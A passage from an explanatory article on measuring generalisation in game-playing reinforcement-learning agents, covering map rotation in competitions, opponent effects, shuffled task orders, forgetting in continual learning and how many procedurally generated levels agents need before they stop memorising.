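A better solution is to report results separately for each round's maps. The organisers would close submissions before revealing a round's maps, keep a frozen copy of every agent, and run each copy on the maps from all rounds, including those added later. Jidi already runs the entrants' code on its platform, so it would mainly need to store the old versions.

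The table below shows possible results for two imaginary entrants. Bold marks first exposure, the round in which an agent plays a set of maps that the organisers have just revealed.

| Entrant | Version from | Round 2 maps | Round 3 maps | Round 4 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | Round 2 | **20%** | 20% | 20% |
| | Round 3 | 90% | **20%** | 20% |
| | Round 4 | 90% | 90% | **20%** |
| Learner | Round 2 | **40%** | 40% | 40% |
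| | Round 3 | 80% | **55%** | 55% |
| | Round 4 | 85% | 85% | **70%** |

The first-exposure scores distinguish the two entrants, since the memoriser's stay at 20% while the learner's rise from 40% to 70%. Improvement on the round 2 maps after training doesn't distinguish them, because both do much better once they have trained on those maps.

First-exposure scores from different rounds come from different maps, so a rise could mean that the later maps are easier. The round 4 column avoids this problem because all three versions of an agent play the same maps, and none has trained on them. The learner's rise from 40% to 55% to 70% must therefore come from changes to the agent. The rows help check whether the sets of maps differ in difficulty, and the round 2 version of each agent does equally well on all three.

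Better steering would raise an agent's scores on both old and new maps. The difference between the two scores, the generalisation gap, shows whether the agent has also become less dependent on knowing the map. The learner's gap shrinks from 25 points in round 3 to 15 in round 4. The table can't show whether the extra training maps or some other change to the program produced the improvement. Finding out would require training the same program on smaller and larger sets of maps.

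### How opponents affect the results

An agent's result on a map also depends on who it plays. Wang and colleagues saw some agents in the Running game deliberately push opponents against the walls to slow them down, or block their way at turns. An agent that is good at this can navigate an unfamiliar map badly and still beat a good navigator.

Swiss-system pairing also makes win rates harder to compare. An agent that improves tends to meet stronger opponents, so its win rate may hardly change.

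The opponent can have a large effect on an agent's results, as experiments with microRTS show. In this simple strategy game, two players gather resources, build units and fight. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, trained an agent with PPO, froze it, and had it play 100 games against each of 12 opponents, all on one of its training maps. It won every game against TMA, the winner of the 2024 microRTS competition, but won 55% of its decisive games against obiBotKenobi and 1% against RAISocketAI.

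The agent had trained against TMA but not against the other two, so it may have learned to beat particular opponents, much as agents learn particular maps. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also won at least 96% of its games against each of four other opponents it hadn't trained against, all weaker than obiBotKenobi and RAISocketAI. If a contest introduces new maps while its entrants are changing, a difference of this size could easily hide the effect of the maps.

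Win rates in two-player contests have another problem. Without draws, every win for one entrant is a loss for another, so the average win rate across a full round-robin is 50% on every map, however badly everyone plays. In a 2023 StarCraft tournament at the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment, nine programs played on five maps from earlier tournaments and five drawn at random from a large pool, according to a blog post on the results, *AIIDE 2023*. The average win rate was 50% on both sets.

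Individual programs could still have done better or worse on the new maps, but no program's average differed by more than four percentage points between the two sets. The particular map mattered more than whether it was new. Stardust, the runner-up, won 71% of its games on one familiar map and 90% on another. The blogger suspects it struggled on the first because narrow bridges make the bases easy to defend. The results suggest that no program depended much more on familiar maps than its rivals did. They can't show whether all nine played worse on the new maps, and the blogger doesn't say whether entrants knew those maps in advance.

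The completion rates that Wang and colleagues mention don't have this problem, since both agents in a race can get better at finishing. But agents can lower each other's completion rates by ramming and blocking, so a change in tactics could be mistaken for a change in navigation.

The most direct way to separate the effect of maps from that of opponents is to change one and keep the other fixed. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers trained an agent on one map, then tested it on that map and two unseen ones against the same computer-controlled opponents, with 100 matches per pairing.

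| Opponent | Training map | Unseen map 1 | Unseen map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted Roaches | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Hard | 84% | 84% | 78% |
| Harder | 87% | 77% | 82% |
| Very Hard | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| Elite | 31% | 22% | 30% |

The agent usually did a little worse on the unseen maps, but the drop was small compared with the difference between its results against weak and strong opponents. Many of the drops were within the margin of error, which was as large as 11 points for some results. The researchers designed the agent using a good deal of knowledge about StarCraft, partly to help it cope with new maps, so the small drop doesn't mean training on one map is enough in general.

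In the Running game, organisers could go further and let each agent run the maze alone, so that its finishing time would reflect only how well it moves and finds its way. They could measure its skill against opponents separately, using the same set of frozen opponents in every round. BYU Frost Lab's *Indoor Exploration Competition* has no opposing agents. Entrants write a program that decides how one or more robots explore a building, and the organisers give everyone the same sensing, movement and communication. Entrants can practise on seven released maps, and a later stage uses held-out ones.

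### Hidden and fresh maps in other contests

The Visual Doom AI Competition of 2016 is one of the few contests to have run separate tracks for known and unknown maps. Agents played the shooting game Doom using the screen image and tried to kill each other. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), written by the organisers, reports that seven of the nine agents on the known-map track could reliably eliminate opponents. That track used a single map that entrants knew in advance. On the unknown-map track, agents played four times on each of three maps they had never seen. IntelAct won that track by a wide margin and was the best agent on all three maps.

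The organisers considered the track with unknown maps much harder, partly because agents couldn't memorise the environment. But the tracks also required different skills. On the known map, an agent could do fairly well by moving at random and aiming accurately. The unknown maps were spacious and contained weapons, armour and medical kits, so a good player also had to decide where to go and what to collect. The difference between an agent's results in the two tracks is therefore not a generalisation gap. IntelAct's consistent lead on three new maps is better evidence of generalisation, though it shows only that IntelAct handled those maps better than its rivals.

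The 2023 Neural MMO competition changed even more at once, testing agents on tasks, maps and opponents that were all absent from training, according to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Neural MMO is a platform on which many agents share one world, and entrants had to train agents that could carry out whatever task they received. There were 1,297 training tasks and 63 evaluation tasks. The best entry scored four times as much as the organisers' baseline after eight hours of training on a single graphics card.

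No entry could have achieved its score by memorising the test maps. But a high score could come from coping well with new maps, understanding new tasks, or playing better in general. Separate tests that changed only the maps, only the tasks or only the opponents would help to tell these causes apart.

Organisers can also do without a fixed pool of maps. The 2025 contest for Planet Wars, a strategy game about capturing planets, used randomly chosen settings for each set of games. According to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*, these included the number of planets, the share that start out neutral, how fast planets grow and how fast transporters travel. The organisers ranked entries by their average win rate across all their games against randomly assigned opponents. Entrants couldn't gain much by memorising a few layouts, but an average over all settings doesn't show whether an agent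 fails badly in unusual ones.

### What the microRTS winner did on known maps

The microRTS competition has used hidden maps for years, though they haven't always counted towards the result. According to *microPhantom* (2020), a paper about one of the entries, the competition published two rankings in every track from 2017 to 2019. One covered only open maps, which the organisers had announced beforehand, and the other combined open and hidden maps. The combined ranking has the same weakness as the overall score in the Running game, because good results on open maps can make up for poor ones on hidden maps.

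The organisers of the 2025 microRTS AI competition listed ten public maps and kept others hidden. They explain in the competition's *General Rules* (2025) that hidden maps discourage entrants from writing strategies for specific maps, a practice that goes against the spirit of the contest, but would give an unfair advantage to any organiser who entered. They therefore use only the public maps for the ranking and publish results on the hidden maps for scientific purposes. This lets organisers take part, but an entrant who wants to win still has good reason to prepare for the ten public maps.

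The 2025 rules also give an agent an hour to practise when it first encounters a new map. It can use the hour for anything, such as playing simulated games, and can save what it learns for later matches. For an agent that uses this hour, the hidden maps are a few-shot test.

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes how an entrant can benefit from preparing for known maps. Its agent, RAISocketAI, won the 2023 microRTS competition and was the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to do so. The competition had eight open maps and four hidden ones, but only the open maps decided the winner. RAISocketAI chose among seven neural networks according to the map. Four were for three particular open maps, and the other three covered all remaining maps, depending on their size.

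On an open map of 32 by 32 squares, a network that had trained only on maps of up to 16 by 16 squares won less than 10% of its games. Goodfriend then trained it further on that map alone, and its win rate rose to more than 90%. If organisers had added this map halfway through a contest like the Running game, RAISocketAI's win rate on it could have risen by over 80 percentage points between two rounds, but that would be little evidence of how well the agent would play on the next new map.

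On an unfamiliar map of the same size, RAISocketAI would have had to use one of its general networks for large maps, which Goodfriend calls "policies of last resort". In testing, these networks won only about 40% of their games and never beat the competition winners of 2020 and 2021. However, they had also received less training and were smaller so that they could compute moves quickly enough, so unfamiliarity wasn't their only handicap. The organisers published results for the four hidden maps, but Goodfriend discusses only the open ones.

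The results on the open maps also show why a first-exposure table would need repeated runs. On one of the smallest maps, RAISocketAI won at least 98% of its games in three batches of matches, but only 5% and 28% in the other two. Goodfriend suspects that the competition's computers sometimes ran slowly, which could have made RAISocketAI lose turns, since it skipped any turn that took it longer than a tenth of a second. Without the separate batches, its 66% average would have looked like a weakness on that map, even though Goodfriend had trained the agent on it.

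## What does shuffling the order of tasks test?

In three of the eight AI-Olympics contests, agents played several sports in one match, and the organisers shuffled the order of the sports. An agent that has memorised a fixed order does badly in these matches. But shuffling doesn't affect an agent that recognises each sport and switches to a policy made for it, as many of the entries did.

### Several sports in one match

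Wang and colleagues call these matches integrated games. Two agents play four to six sports in a row, and the agent that wins most of them wins the series. The six sports have different aims.

| Sport | Aim |
|---|---|
| Running | Be the first to reach the goal line of a maze |
| Wrestling | Stay away from the border line |
| Curling | Take turns throwing stones so that they stop close to the centre |
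| Table hockey | Score goals and defend, without leaving your own half |
| Football | Score goals and defend, moving freely |
| Billiards | Pocket the balls of your assigned colour |

Agents move in the same way in every sport, and the sports share some objects, but similar objects can call for opposite behaviour. A runner has to reach a line while a wrestler has to keep away from one, so an agent that always heads for lines will lose at wrestling. To do well at both, it has to work out which sport it is playing. Table hockey and football are harder to tell apart because their fields look alike. An agent that mistakes football for table hockey might never leave its own half.

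An agent needs only a majority to win a six-sport series, so it can win by four games to two without having learned anything about curling or billiards. Results for each sport would reveal such gaps, but Wang and colleagues don't publish them.

### What a shuffled order rules out

Suppose an agent has a good policy for every sport but can't tell the sports apart, so it runs its policies in a fixed order. Four sports can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and six sports in 720. If all orders are equally likely, each of the agent's *n* policies has a one in *n* chance of meeting the right sport. The average number of matches per series is therefore

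$$n \times \frac{1}{n} = 1$$

The agent uses the right policy in one sport per series on average, however many sports there are. It would do just as well by picking a policy at random for each event. The number of matches varies from one order to another:

| Sports played with the right policy | Orders of four sports | Orders of six sports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 265 |
| 1 | 8 | 264 |
| 2 | 6 | 135 |
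| 3 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | – | 0 |
| 6 | – | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 720 |

If the agent wins whenever it uses the right policy and loses otherwise, it wins more than half of the sports in only 1 of the 24 possible orders of four sports (4%) and 16 of the 720 possible orders of six (2%).

Now suppose the agent recognises each sport with probability *q*. It uses the right policy in a fraction *q* of the sports, whatever their order. If *q* is 0.9 and mistakes in different sports are independent, the agent wins most of the sports in 95% of four-sport series and 98% of six-sport series.

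A shuffled order still reveals some information, because no sport comes up twice. An agent that identifies a sport only once it is over can rule that sport out for the rest of the series. If it guesses among the remaining ones, it will use the right policy in 2.1 of four sports on average, or 2.5 of six. Organisers could prevent this by drawing each event independently, so that sports could repeat.

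They could also measure how much an agent relies on the order by comparing its scores in an order that entrants knew in advance with its scores in shuffled orders. With four sports, it would be easy to run all 24 orders. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results don't show whether any entrant had tried to memorise an order.

### A separate policy for each sport

Wang and colleagues don't say how many agents used a separate policy for each sport, or how these agents identified the sport. Separate policies were a natural choice because, by the time of the six-sport contest in 2023, every sport except football had already had its own contest. An entrant could take the agents built for those contests, add one for football, and write a short program to choose between them.

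The organisers' main example of adaptive play comes from curling, where some agents stopped in front of the hog line, observed the situation, and then moved back to make room for a throw. Wang and colleagues say this fits the contest's aim of having agents adapt during the game instead of reacting from experience.

A simpler explanation is that the behaviour was specific to curling. Agents can see only a limited area, so a programmer who knew the game could have written a rule telling the agent to stop and look before throwing. Training could also have produced this habit, since some participants reported using complex reward shaping (giving an agent extra rewards for behaviour its designers want). A replay would look the same in either case.

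Both explanations could be partly right. An agent whose throws depend on where the other stones lie is responding to the current game rather than replaying a fixed sequence of actions. This is evidence of skill at curling, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a sport it has no policy for. Wang and colleagues' interpretation would be more convincing if the same agent also stopped to look around in an unfamiliar sport.

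Two entries in the 2020 GVGAI competition also switched between policies. Hu and colleagues report that Visionpack had one policy for each of the three games and identified the game by its screen size, which was now the same for all levels of a game. Visionpack still finished last. Each of its policies had trained on a single level, so the policy it chose was probably poor at the hidden levels even when it identified the game correctly.

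Visionpack2 had two policies for GoldDigger, each trained on one of the two public levels, and an image classifier that recognised the layout and chose between them. This is close to memorising the layouts. The hidden level joined halves of both training levels, so neither policy had seen the whole layout, and the classifier could only choose a policy, not improve it. Visionpack2 finished below the random player.

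### Games that entrants haven't prepared for

Wang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could add new tasks in every round. An agent with six policies would then have to play a seventh sport using a policy made for a different one. As with new maps, this would test generalisation only in the sport's first round, before entrants had time to write a policy for it.

Organisers could also change the rules of a sport without changing how it looks. For example, they could keep the maze and its red line but decide that the agent that crosses the line loses. An agent that identifies sports by appearance would choose its running policy and head for the line. For the test to be fair, agents would need a way to discover the new rule, such as a reward signal and several attempts. Otherwise even an excellent learner would have no reason to avoid the line.

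An agent with many stored policies can use such attempts to choose among them. The system in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) stores a few hundred variants of its policy for each task it learns in a set of small grid worlds. When a new task arrives, it gives a varied selection of these policies a short trial and continues training from one that adapts well. Lillo and Cheney found that the policy with the best score on its original task was often not the best starting point for the next one. Because the system chooses by trial, it doesn't need to recognise the task, but it does need the practice time of a few-shot test.

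### Forgetting and transfer

The order of tasks in a test need not match the order in which an agent learned them. AI-Olympics entrants could train their agents on the sports in any order before a contest. If they trained a separate network for each sport, learning wrestling couldn't make an agent worse at running. Training order matters when a single network learns one task after another, which researchers call continual reinforcement learning.

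Training on a new task changes the network weights that the agent relied on for earlier tasks, so its performance on those tasks can collapse. This is called forgetting. Earlier training can also help the agent learn a later task, which is called forward transfer.

Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, define both precisely. Suppose an agent trains on *T* tasks for *N* steps each, and let $q_i(t)$ be its normalised return on task *i* after *t* steps in total. Average forgetting is

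$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[q_i(iN) - q_i(TN)\right]$$

Forgetting is the agent's score on a task just after training on it minus its score on that task at the end of the whole sequence. If an agent scores 0.9 on a maze game after practising it, but 0.2 after learning five more games, its forgetting is 0.7. A negative value means later training improved the earlier skill. Forward transfer compares the agent's average score while learning a task with that of an agent learning the same task from scratch.

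*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measured forgetting in tasks built from the shooting game Doom. Its main sequence has eight tasks, some with conflicting aims. In one, the agent has to find and shoot enemies, while in another it has to hide from them. With fine-tuning, which continues training the same network, average forgetting was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a fully trained agent. With PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes that part, the agent forgot almost nothing.

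In *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025), the tasks are kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents work together to deliver soup. A program generates the kitchens. A score of 1 means the team delivers as much soup as one perfect cook working alone. After a sequence of small, easy kitchens, fine-tuning averaged 0.05 across all of them, while PackNet averaged 1.75.

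In both benchmarks, the agent is told which task it is playing, so they don't test whether it can recognise the task. By default, each task also has its own output layer, the last part of the network, which chooses the action. This resembles the separate policies in AI-Olympics, except that the tasks share the rest of the network. On COOM's eight tasks, replacing the separate output layers with a single shared one cut the average performance of a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from 0.65 to 0.32. EWC discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In MEAL, the same replacement reduced the scores of three methods, including EWC, to about a third.

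Protecting old skills can also make new ones harder to learn. In MEAL, EWC averaged 1.60 on a sequence of 10 kitchens but only 0.23 on a sequence of 100. A variant that gradually relaxes its protection of older tasks scored 1.55 on the shorter sequence and 1.45 on the longer one. Experiments in this field usually include only a handful of tasks, so they can make two methods look equally good when one would do worse on a longer sequence.

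### What happens when the training order changes

Many experiments use only one task order. Tomilin and colleagues wrote an option for shuffling COOM's tasks but didn't have the computing power to test it properly, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. Average forgetting across all methods was 0.38 on the first task, Pitfall, and 0.16 on the seventh, Run and Gun. Pitfall may be harder to remember, but the agents also spent much longer training on other tasks after learning it.

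COOM does test whether earlier tasks help with later ones. Agents learned the last four tasks either from scratch or after training on the first four. When all the tasks had the same aim, the earlier training raised average performance on the last four from 0.60 to 0.67. When the aims differed, it raised the average only from 0.62 to 0.64. The results for individual methods varied so much between runs that these small gains are weak evidence.

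MEAL has a similar test with a larger effect. One group of agents trained on five easy kitchens, then five medium ones, then five hard ones. They averaged 0.65 on the hard kitchens, compared with 0.33 for agents that trained only on hard kitchens for the same total time. There was no clear difference on the medium kitchens. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that early success on easy kitchens gave the agents useful habits. However, the two groups trained on different kitchens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. That would require another group to train on the same 15 kitchens with the hard ones first.

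Alyahya and colleagues isolated the effect of order by training agents on six Atari games in a randomly chosen order and then in reverse. They did the same with six versions of CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, which differ mainly in how they look. They tested two agents. DreamerV3 learns to predict how a game will respond and practises inside its own predictions. ARROW is a version of DreamerV3 that uses half of its memory for a random sample of everything it has played. A score of 0 is random play, and 1 is ARROW's score when trained on that game alone. The table gives medians over five runs.

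| Agent and games | Order | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Atari | Original | 2.26 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| | Reversed | 0.89 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| ARROW, Atari | Original | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| | Reversed | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | Original | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| | Reversed | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| ARROW, CoinRun | Original | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
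| | Reversed | −0.06 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

Reversing the order of the Atari games cut DreamerV3's forgetting by more than half, but only because the agent had learned less to begin with. Its final score was about the same as random play in both orders. In the original order, it must have scored above 2 on at least one game before losing that skill, and Alyahya and colleagues mention its unusually high performance on Frostbite. A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's scores before and after the forgetting.

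Alyahya and colleagues use the reversed order mainly to check their conclusions, and they say the agents rank the same in both orders. ARROW did forget much less than DreamerV3 in both. But on Atari, DreamerV3 had better forward transfer than ARROW in the original order and worse in the reversed order. The order also affected which agent seemed to learn faster. In four of five runs in the original order, DreamerV3 reached 85% of the best score by any agent, while ARROW never did. In the reversed order, ARROW reached the equivalent threshold in three runs and DreamerV3 in none.

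On CoinRun, Alyahya and colleagues trace ARROW's forgetting in the original task order to the last version of the game, in which the camera no longer stays centred on the player. The forgetting disappeared when agents learned this version first.

The order of tasks also affected learning more than forgetting in an earlier experiment with simulated robots. *Continual World* (2021), which presents a benchmark of ten robotic tasks, reports that EWC's average performance fell from 0.66 to 0.46 when the tasks were reordered, while its forgetting stayed almost the same, at 0.03 and 0.02. EWC kept what it had learned in both orders but learned the tasks less well in the second. Fine-tuning scored 0.10 in both orders, the score an agent would get by mastering only the last of the ten tasks. The ranking of the methods didn't change.

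Alyahya and colleagues acknowledge that two orders are a small sample of the 720 possible with six games. Three tasks have only six possible orders, and *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) covers them all for three simulated walking and swimming robots. When the tasks shared one output layer, performance depended strongly on the order, and the agent forgot a lot after every switch. With a separate output for each task, results were more stable across all six orders.

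Differences between orders can also be due to chance, since two training runs in the same order rarely give identical results. Bell and Lawrence controlled for this in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), a study of classification tasks. For each set of six tasks, they trained one network in a random order, a second in the same order with a different random seed, and a third in a new order. They used the difference between the first two to measure chance variation, and found that order had a significant effect beyond it.

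Researchers don't yet agree on what makes a good order. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) recounts that Bell and Lawrence expected the best results when neighbouring tasks were similar, but found the opposite. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) derives a different rule from a simplified mathematical model. Under this rule, when tasks are similar on average, the network should learn the least typical task first and the most typical last. ARROW's CoinRun results fit the first half of the rule, since the agent did better when it started with the unusual camera. But reversing the order also moved every other version of the game, so starting with that camera may not be the only reason the agent improved.

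## How many levels must an agent train on before it stops memorising them?

The number depends on the game, the agent's neural network and how the agent trains. In controlled studies, agents have needed from about 1,000 to about 100,000 training levels before they performed equally well on new and familiar levels. Competitions with hand-made levels offered far fewer: 47 in the Sonic benchmark, two or three per game in the GVGAI competition, and two new maps per round in the AI-Olympics maze race.

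Researchers can study larger numbers of levels through procedural generation, in which a program makes levels using random choices. Each random seed gives a different level of the same game. A researcher can train one agent on 100 seeds, another on 1,000 and another on 10,000, then test them all on new seeds. Plotting scores against the number of training seeds gives one curve for the training levels and one for the held-out levels. The distance between the curves is the generalisation gap.

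### The CoinRun experiment

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a platform game called CoinRun for this purpose. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and collect a single coin at the far right, which is the only reward. (An agent can also succeed by learning to run right without looking for the coin, and its score would be the same.)

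Eight agents each trained on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in total. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, and none trained on the test levels. Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of two networks, a simple one from early work on Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

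| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With only 100 training levels, the choice of network made no difference to the score on new levels. With more training levels, the deeper network scored higher than the simple one. After training on 4,000 levels, the gap between its scores on training and new levels was 1.8 percentage points, about the same as the simple network's gap after 16,000. A still larger version did better, but adding more layers soon brought smaller gains.

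Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried several standard ways of discouraging a network from memorising:

- L2 regularisation penalises large weights.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.
- Data augmentation, in this case, covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network.

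All four raised the score on new levels. Combining three of them helped only slightly more than using one, which suggests they correct much the same problem.

Randomness during training helped more than any of these methods. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied. Randomness can make an agent generalise somewhat better and still leave it able to memorise most of its training levels. Zhang and colleagues found that agents memorised mazes despite sticky actions, but that they scored slightly better on new mazes when training included random starting positions. The CoinRun agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with L2 regularisation, so the comparison between methods isn't exact.

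### Why memorising gives way to general rules

The CoinRun agent with unlimited training levels played about two million episodes. In that many episodes, an agent with 100 training levels would play each one about 20,000 times, while an agent with 16,000 would play each one about 125 times.

Training changes the network's weights a little after each batch of play. Every level with a pit reinforces a change that helps the agent jump over any pit. If a change helps on only one level and that level rarely comes up, it gets little reinforcement, and changes made for other levels may undo it. With few levels, both kinds of change raise the score, and training doesn't favour the general one. As the number of levels grows, general rules become a much easier way to score well.

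An agent can master the random-reward mazes of Zhang and colleagues only by memorising them, so they show how memorising gets harder as the number of training levels grows. The table gives the average score of the three best agents on these mazes and on ordinary ones. The highest possible score is 2.1.

| Training mazes | Ordinary mazes, training score | Ordinary mazes, held-out score | Random-reward mazes, training score |
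|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Agents could memorise 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, but not 10,000. In the ordinary mazes, their training score stayed at the maximum however many mazes they trained on, because a general rule works for any number of mazes. Their held-out score was already close to the maximum with 1,000 training mazes, so agents can start to generalise before there are too many mazes to memorise.

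The design of the network affects which solution it finds. Zhang and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a multi-layer perceptron. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere on the screen, so it tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. A multi-layer perceptron has separate connections for each position, so it has to learn about each one separately. After training on 100 ordinary mazes, the perceptron averaged 0.9 on new mazes and the convolutional network averaged 1.2.

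The perceptron was slightly better at memorising random rewards, so its lower score on new mazes might have come from its greater capacity to memorise. To check, Zhang and colleagues built a larger convolutional network. It memorised 10,000 random-reward mazes better than the perceptron (1.6 against 1.3) but still scored higher on new ordinary mazes. They conclude that an agent generalises well when the assumptions built into its network suit the game. They add that no one has a general way to measure this fit.

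### Mazes that take 64,000 levels

A different maze game needed far more levels. In RandomMazes, also from the CoinRun paper, a program generates square mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it, and its network has memory so it can track where it has been.

| Training mazes | Training mazes solved (%) | New mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
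| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 11.7 points in RandomMazes but 0.3 in CoinRun with the deeper network. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that needing memory makes it harder to generalise, and they question whether the type of memory they used suits the task.

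Memorising may also help more in a maze that the agent sees only part of, as in the AI-Olympics Running game. In CoinRun, the best move depends mostly on the obstacle ahead, so knowing the rest of the level helps less.

### When more levels raise the training score

In most machine learning, a bigger training set makes it harder to score perfectly on that set, and the simple network's results in CoinRun follow this pattern. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of the game with several coins, larger levels and moving monsters, the training score fell and then rose as levels were added. With 100 training levels, agents averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 while the score on new levels rose to 8.9. With 409,600 levels, both scores were 15.2.

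The dip probably occurs because 1,600 levels are too many to memorise well and too few to teach all the general skills. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels that the generator produces. Generalising between training levels raises the training score because an agent can learn to jump in an easy level and then use the skill in a hard one, where it might never have found a reward by chance.

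*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) reports results for agents that each trained on a single, especially hard level from one of eight Procgen games. After 200 million steps, the average score was zero in all eight games. The agents had only one level to memorise, but they never found a solution to it.

An unlimited supply of levels doesn't help if all of them are too hard for an untrained agent. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four GVGAI games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. For others, the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

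In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, agents that trained only at the highest difficulty never won a test level of that difficulty. Agents whose training levels rose in difficulty won 57% of those test levels. Training with rising difficulty failed in Boulderdash, a game about collecting gems under falling boulders. Agents stopped winning at a difficulty of about 0.2, so they never practised on hard levels. They scored 4.9 on the hardest test levels, compared with 8.3 for agents that trained only at full difficulty.

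Justesen and colleagues also tested the agents on each game's five hand-made levels. The Frogs agents that won 57% of the generated levels won none of the hand-made ones. In Zelda, agents trained on four hand-made levels averaged 1.9 points on the fifth, while agents trained for the same amount on generated levels of rising difficulty averaged 1.0. Four levels from the same source as the test level helped more in this game than a practically endless supply from a different source, although neither score is close to the maximum of 8. The curves for CoinRun and RandomMazes therefore apply only to new levels from the same generator.

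Adding hand-made levels doesn't always help. In *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games*, Bergdahl, Sestini and Gisslén (2024) trained agents on 5, 10 or 20 of 40 levels of Plants vs. Zombies and tested them on all 40. The agents won 43.9%, 42.9% and 42.2% of their games, respectively. An agent that chose strategies at random won 39.3%, and agents trained separately for each level won 57.1%. Bergdahl and colleagues conclude that each level needs its own strategy, which leaves few general rules to learn. But 20 levels may also be too few, and with a fixed number of training episodes, an agent trained on more levels gets less practice on each.

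### Why Procgen uses 500 levels

CoinRun became the first of the 16 Procgen games, which range from mazes to shooting games. Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the smaller sets. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones.

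The Procgen paper nevertheless recommends training on 500 levels, partly to limit the computation needed. A single training run takes about 24 hours on one graphics card, so few researchers could repeat the full curve for 16 games. The other reason is that 500 is near the point where agents begin to generalise, which leaves plenty of room for a better method to show an improvement. For researchers with less computing power, Procgen has an easy mode with 200 training levels and runs of about three hours, but neither 200 nor 500 marks a point at which agents stop memorising.

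Drawing levels in random order also matters. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed, endless sequence of levels, where agents had to complete each level to reach the next, much as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became good at the first several levels. When tested on levels in random order, however, they turned out to have learned almost nothing general. They had rarely got past the 20th level in training, so they had learned from only a small set of levels.

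To compare games with different scoring systems, Cobbe and colleagues use a normalised return:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

*R* is the agent's average score, *R*<sub>max</sub> is roughly the highest score attainable, and *R*<sub>min</sub> is the score of an agent that trained without seeing the screen. In Procgen's CoinRun, *R*<sub>min</sub> is 5 out of 10, so an agent can collect the coin in half the levels without seeing them. The original CoinRun differs in some details, but solving 67% of new levels after training on 100 is probably less impressive than it sounds.

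### Small gaps between poor scores

Some Procgen games have a small gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels only because agents play badly on both. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) examined this by measuring how well a player that moves at random does on the same levels. The agents trained with PPO on 200 easy levels for eight million steps, about a third of the usual number. In the table, a normalised score of 0 is what an agent can get without seeing the screen.

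| Game | Random player, new levels | PPO, new levels | PPO, normalised | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
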